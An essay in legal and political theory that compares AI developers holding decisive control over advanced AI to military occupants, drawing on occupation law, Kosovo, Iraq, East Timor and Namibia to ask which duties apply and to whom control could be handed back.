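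On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team test that monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee ensure that problems are fixed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not appoint a common government auditor or set a single testing method.

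Embedded evaluators could be more useful than Kosovo's panel in one respect, because they can see a problem while the company can still prevent it. Residents of the lead-contaminated camps waited years for anyone outside the mission to judge their complaint. But neither the evaluators nor the Accord's auditors can stop a release or award compensation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei has asked for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of development. Unless governments adopt such rules, the companies decide what to do about the problems outsiders report.

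### Why occupation law is relevant

A brief search found no published work that applies the law of occupation to AI developers, so the comparison below is an argument from the law itself. Related work uses other legal models. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers of AI assistants owe their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. On this account, the duties arise when a developer has control over users' interests and has undertaken to act for them, which it can do by designing an assistant that presents itself as being on the user's side. Control alone is not enough, since employers have it without being fiduciaries. The duties are owed to particular users, so they do not cover someone who never uses the product but is affected by it.

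Administrative law starts from a grant of power. In the United States, Congress may delegate decisions to an expert agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and courts can check whether the agency gave its real reasons. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes similar limits on decisions that people delegate to AI systems. This model would suit an agency that a legislature created to regulate AI, but it does not fit the developers' own power because no legislature delegated it to them.

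Under occupation law, an army has an occupant's duties once it controls a territory, even if it never promised to look after the people there and nobody granted it power. Applied to AI, the same principle would impose duties on a company even if it had never called itself a steward or had withdrawn that claim.

### Which rules carry over

Each rule of occupation law exists for a reason, and that reason may not apply to AI. The table assumes that a company or state has acquired decisive control.

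| Rule | Premise | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties follow control | People need protection from whoever has power over them, however it was acquired | Holds, to the extent of its control | Holds, including for people abroad |
| Time gives no title | The power belongs to someone else | Holds for power over people, but not for software the company built | Holds for foreigners; its own citizens can authorise it |
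| Only security or the beneficiaries' good may justify a measure | The holder has no right to profit from its position | Fails for ordinary business; can hold for exceptional decisions | Holds, but a state may mistake its own advantage for security |
| Use without ownership | The property had an earlier owner, and its capital is distinct from its yield | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| Provision of essentials | People depend on supplies that the holder controls | Holds once people cannot do without its systems or replace them | Holds on the same condition |
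| No waiver of rights | People under control cannot freely refuse | Holds if users have nowhere else to go | Holds for people it can coerce |
| Outside review | A holder cannot judge its own conduct fairly | Holds | Holds |
| Control must end | Someone is entitled to take over | Holds in principle, but no body can receive it | The same, if the state claims to act for humanity |

On the first rule, the International Court of Justice's approach to Gaza, which makes duties proportionate to control, is more useful than a single threshold. Under this approach, a company that leads in one dangerous capability can have duties concerning that capability without being treated as a government. The test must also apply to whoever actually makes the decisions. Chinnappa (2019), in *The United States and the Coalition Provisional Authority*, points out that the legal status of the body that governed Iraq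 was unclear in both American and international law. An AI steward's status could be similarly unclear if it acted through a foundation, a subsidiary or a contractor.

The rule on motives is the hardest for a company to follow. An occupant may not pursue its own economic interests, and a company under the same rule could not sell its product. A narrower version would apply only to choices that decisive control makes possible, such as which government receives a capability that no other supplier offers. Revenue should not count in those decisions. A state has less need to profit, but it has rivals. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. That may justify a democratic government's policy, but a steward for all of humanity would also have to show how the policy served people in those states.

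The idea of use without ownership does not fit AI models well, because use does not wear out a model and the company usually owns it. Part of the idea could apply to the proceeds. A steward might keep an ordinary return on its investment and pay any profit that came from decisive control into a fund that outsiders manage. Given the complaints about Iraq's oil fund, the managers should have to award contracts by competitive bidding.

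Provision and waiver both depend on whether people have alternatives. Caputo suggests that access to computing power may someday become essential to modern life, and that people may need enforceable rights to it. Even then, a duty like the Fourth Geneva Convention's duty to accept relief would be easier to justify than a duty to supply everyone. A steward that refuses to provide an essential service should not stop others from providing it. If it withdrew a service after people had come to depend on it, its position would be like Israel's with Gaza's electricity, where past control created a duty.

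Most users accept a company's terms, including any waiver of their rights, without being able to change them. Lange notes that fiduciary law typically treats an undertaking as binding even where the contract disclaims it. Occupation law would disregard the user's agreement altogether. That would be excessive for someone who can choose among several assistants, but it becomes reasonable as the alternatives disappear.

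Outside review transfers best, but AI could make it harder to carry out. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) tested a hypothetical superintelligent AI with limited governing powers against six requirements, including accountability and the ability to correct it, and found that this arrangement failed four. Checks that are independent in human institutions began to fail together, because each depends on people understanding what the ruler is doing. The paper examined an AI that governs, but a company whose AI did most of its work could gain a similar advantage over its auditors. Auditors of Iraq's oil revenue lacked meters but knew what a meter should measure, whereas auditors of such a company might not know what to measure. Giving reviewers their powers while they can still follow the work would therefore be safer.

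### Nobody to hand it back to

Advanced AI has no reversioner, meaning a party to whom control could return, because nobody controlled it before its developers did and humanity has no institution that could take over. The reply to Blum's argument about the West Bank applies here, because people need protection whether or not there was a rightful earlier ruler. A steward could not treat the lack of a recipient as permission to keep control, but it would still need to know what giving up control required.

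The International Court of Justice told South Africa to leave Namibia nineteen years before a Namibian state existed, so the lack of a government there did not excuse South Africa for staying. The UN General Assembly had set up a council in 1967 to administer the territory until independence, but South Africa never let it in. An AI steward's situation is different because the Namibians were a particular people in a particular territory, while humanity, though easy to define, has never acted as a political unit. Nor did anybody give AI developers a mandate that the UN could revoke, as it revoked South Africa's.

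A national government has courts, officials and the power to enforce its decisions, as Anthropic found in June. It could reasonably take control of how AI is used in its own territory, much as East Timor's elected leaders took over East Timor, but it would be a poor recipient of power over everyone else. When King Leopold lost the Congo, control passed to another ruler that the Congolese had not chosen. The US government's review of AI models also shows how little outsiders may learn. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish its framework for the review, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate so important a technology.

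**An international agency.** A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that AI needs its own institution, just as nuclear technology led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on technology and international law, describes how American and British campaigners tried and failed to put aviation and later atomic energy under international control, leaving only more modest forms of oversight. The atomic agency inspects nuclear facilities but does not run them, so a similar body for AI would be a reviewer more than a recipient. If the Security Council were in charge, a single permanent member could block changes, as happened with Kosovo's status. Many countries might also have little say. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites a UN finding that seven wealthy countries took part in all of the prominent international AI initiatives examined,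 while more than a hundred took part in none.

**Trustees or another developer.** The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust each oversee a developer on the public's behalf, but the public does not choose their members. In East Timor, Vieira de Mello appointed the members of a similar body, the National Council, which could not force him to accept its decisions. If OpenAI kept its promise to help a safer competitor, control would only move from one developer to another, and OpenAI would decide which competitor qualified. Resolution 2803 has a similar problem because it does not say who judges the Palestinian Authority's reforms.

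A steward could hand control to everyone separately, which would avoid the need for a world body. Altman wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". But people who use a service do not control it, since the provider can change its terms or cut them off. Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it works, would transfer much more control. It would also be irreversible, like UNMIK's sale of Kosovo's firms, and people who wanted to misuse the model would get it too. Altman gives the example of models that could make it easier to create a new pathogen.

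**A new representative body.** East Timor is the most encouraging precedent, because its people had voted before the UN took over and an elected assembly wrote the constitution. For AI, the electorate would be the whole world, and no vote has taken place. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) calls today's regulation of AI in Europe and America "administration without consent", and argues that legitimate rule must begin with people agreeing to it and taking part. A steward could fund or support such a process, but it should not choose the delegates itself, which is what the occupying powers did with Iraq's Governing Council.

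None of these candidates could receive all of the power. The most plausible arrangement would divide it, with national legislatures deciding how AI is used in their countries and an international body inspecting the most capable systems. People in countries without elected governments would still have little influence over how AI is used or inspected.

An occupation can also end without a formal transfer, once the army loses its authority over the territory. A steward's control could end this way if competitors caught up or new laws limited what it could do. Sharing the technology more widely would speed this up but would increase the risk of misuse, so the steward would have a real safety argument for delaying it. Its exceptional powers should therefore expire on a set date unless an outside body extends them, so that they cannot continue by default as UNMIK's have.

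### Whether developers govern anyone

A developer cannot arrest people, tax them or take their land. An occupant controls the only government the inhabitants have, whereas a developer's customers can go elsewhere, and someone who dislikes AI can often avoid using it. If governing means making rules that people must obey, today's developers mostly do not govern, and it would be unreasonable to hold them to all of an occupant's duties.

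But a company can become a ruler gradually. *Silicon Sovereigns* compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which once controlled half of world trade and had its own army, though the essay acknowledges that modern companies may not have comparable economic or military power. The East India Company began as a trading business. It obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, but the British Parliament did not pass its first major law regulating the Company's rule until 1773, after a terrible famine in Bengal. Rules that applied only after everyone agreed that the Company was a government would have come too late.

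AI could give a developer influence over public decisions without any such grant. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to take on some of the work of writing, interpreting and enforcing law. If a tax office or court relied on one company's agents, the company's choices about how they interpreted a statute could affect people who had never been its customers. Officials might be unable to do their work without the company, even though it held no public office.

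The ICRC's experts thought that the ability to govern was enough for an occupation, as in wartime Denmark. Applying that test literally to AI would cover too much, since a company might be able to cause enormous harm without being able to direct anyone's government. A more workable test is whether public authorities could still overrule the developer and replace its systems within a reasonable time. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could overrule a developer.

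### Making AI instead of seizing it

An occupant takes something by force, whereas a developer invests money and work to create something new. This is a good objection to applying the rules that protect an earlier owner to a developer. A company does not have to return a model it built, and its profit is not pillage, though disputes about whether it had the right to use particular training data are a separate matter.

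Developers of systems such as ChatGPT built on machine learning that began in publicly funded universities, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*. By 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. This history supports a public claim to some of the benefits, for example through taxes or access for researchers. It does not make the public the owner of every model, since companies in many industries build on public research without the public owning their products.

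The rules about control apply whether or not the holder did anything wrong to get it. Suppose a landowner digs the only working well in a village during a drought. His neighbours now depend on him for water, but owning the well does not entitle him to decide who may stand for mayor. Similarly, a developer's ownership of its model is a good reason to refuse a demand to hand over the software, but a poor basis for claiming authority to make decisions for other people.

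### Conserving an order that is already changing

Occupants must keep the existing laws unless absolutely prevented, and an AI developer could hardly follow an equivalent rule. Releasing a new model changes jobs, schools and security even if the developer wants none of those effects. Competitors are releasing models too, so a steward that stopped releasing them would not preserve the world as it was. Even in Kosovo, which had a written legal code to preserve, people disagreed about whether to keep the law of 1999 or 1989.

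The reason for the occupant's duty is easier to apply to an AI steward than the duty itself. A temporary ruler should not settle questions that belong to the people who will live with the answers. For a steward, this would mean not using its systems to decide elections or rewrite constitutions, and not making governments so dependent on it that they could no longer refuse it. The Israeli Supreme Court's test for lasting investments requires them to leave fundamental institutions substantially unchanged. Under that test, a steward could introduce a new medicine but not an automated court that people could not replace.

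The steward would also need emergency powers. Altman writes that OpenAI may sometimes have to give people less freedom to use AI in exchange for more protection from its dangers. The nearest equivalent in occupation law is the occupant's security powers, which allow new rules only when they are essential for a permitted purpose. A temporary block on instructions for making a pathogen could meet that standard, but a general restriction on public use of AI, made permanent because the danger might return, would be much harder to defend.

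Pausing development would come closest to leaving these choices open. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because other states would continue and people would lose the benefits. He instead proposes a slower pace, with legal limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors with little human involvement. Slowing down would give legislatures and reviewers time to act, and people could use that time better if they had already agreed who would decide when development could speed up again.
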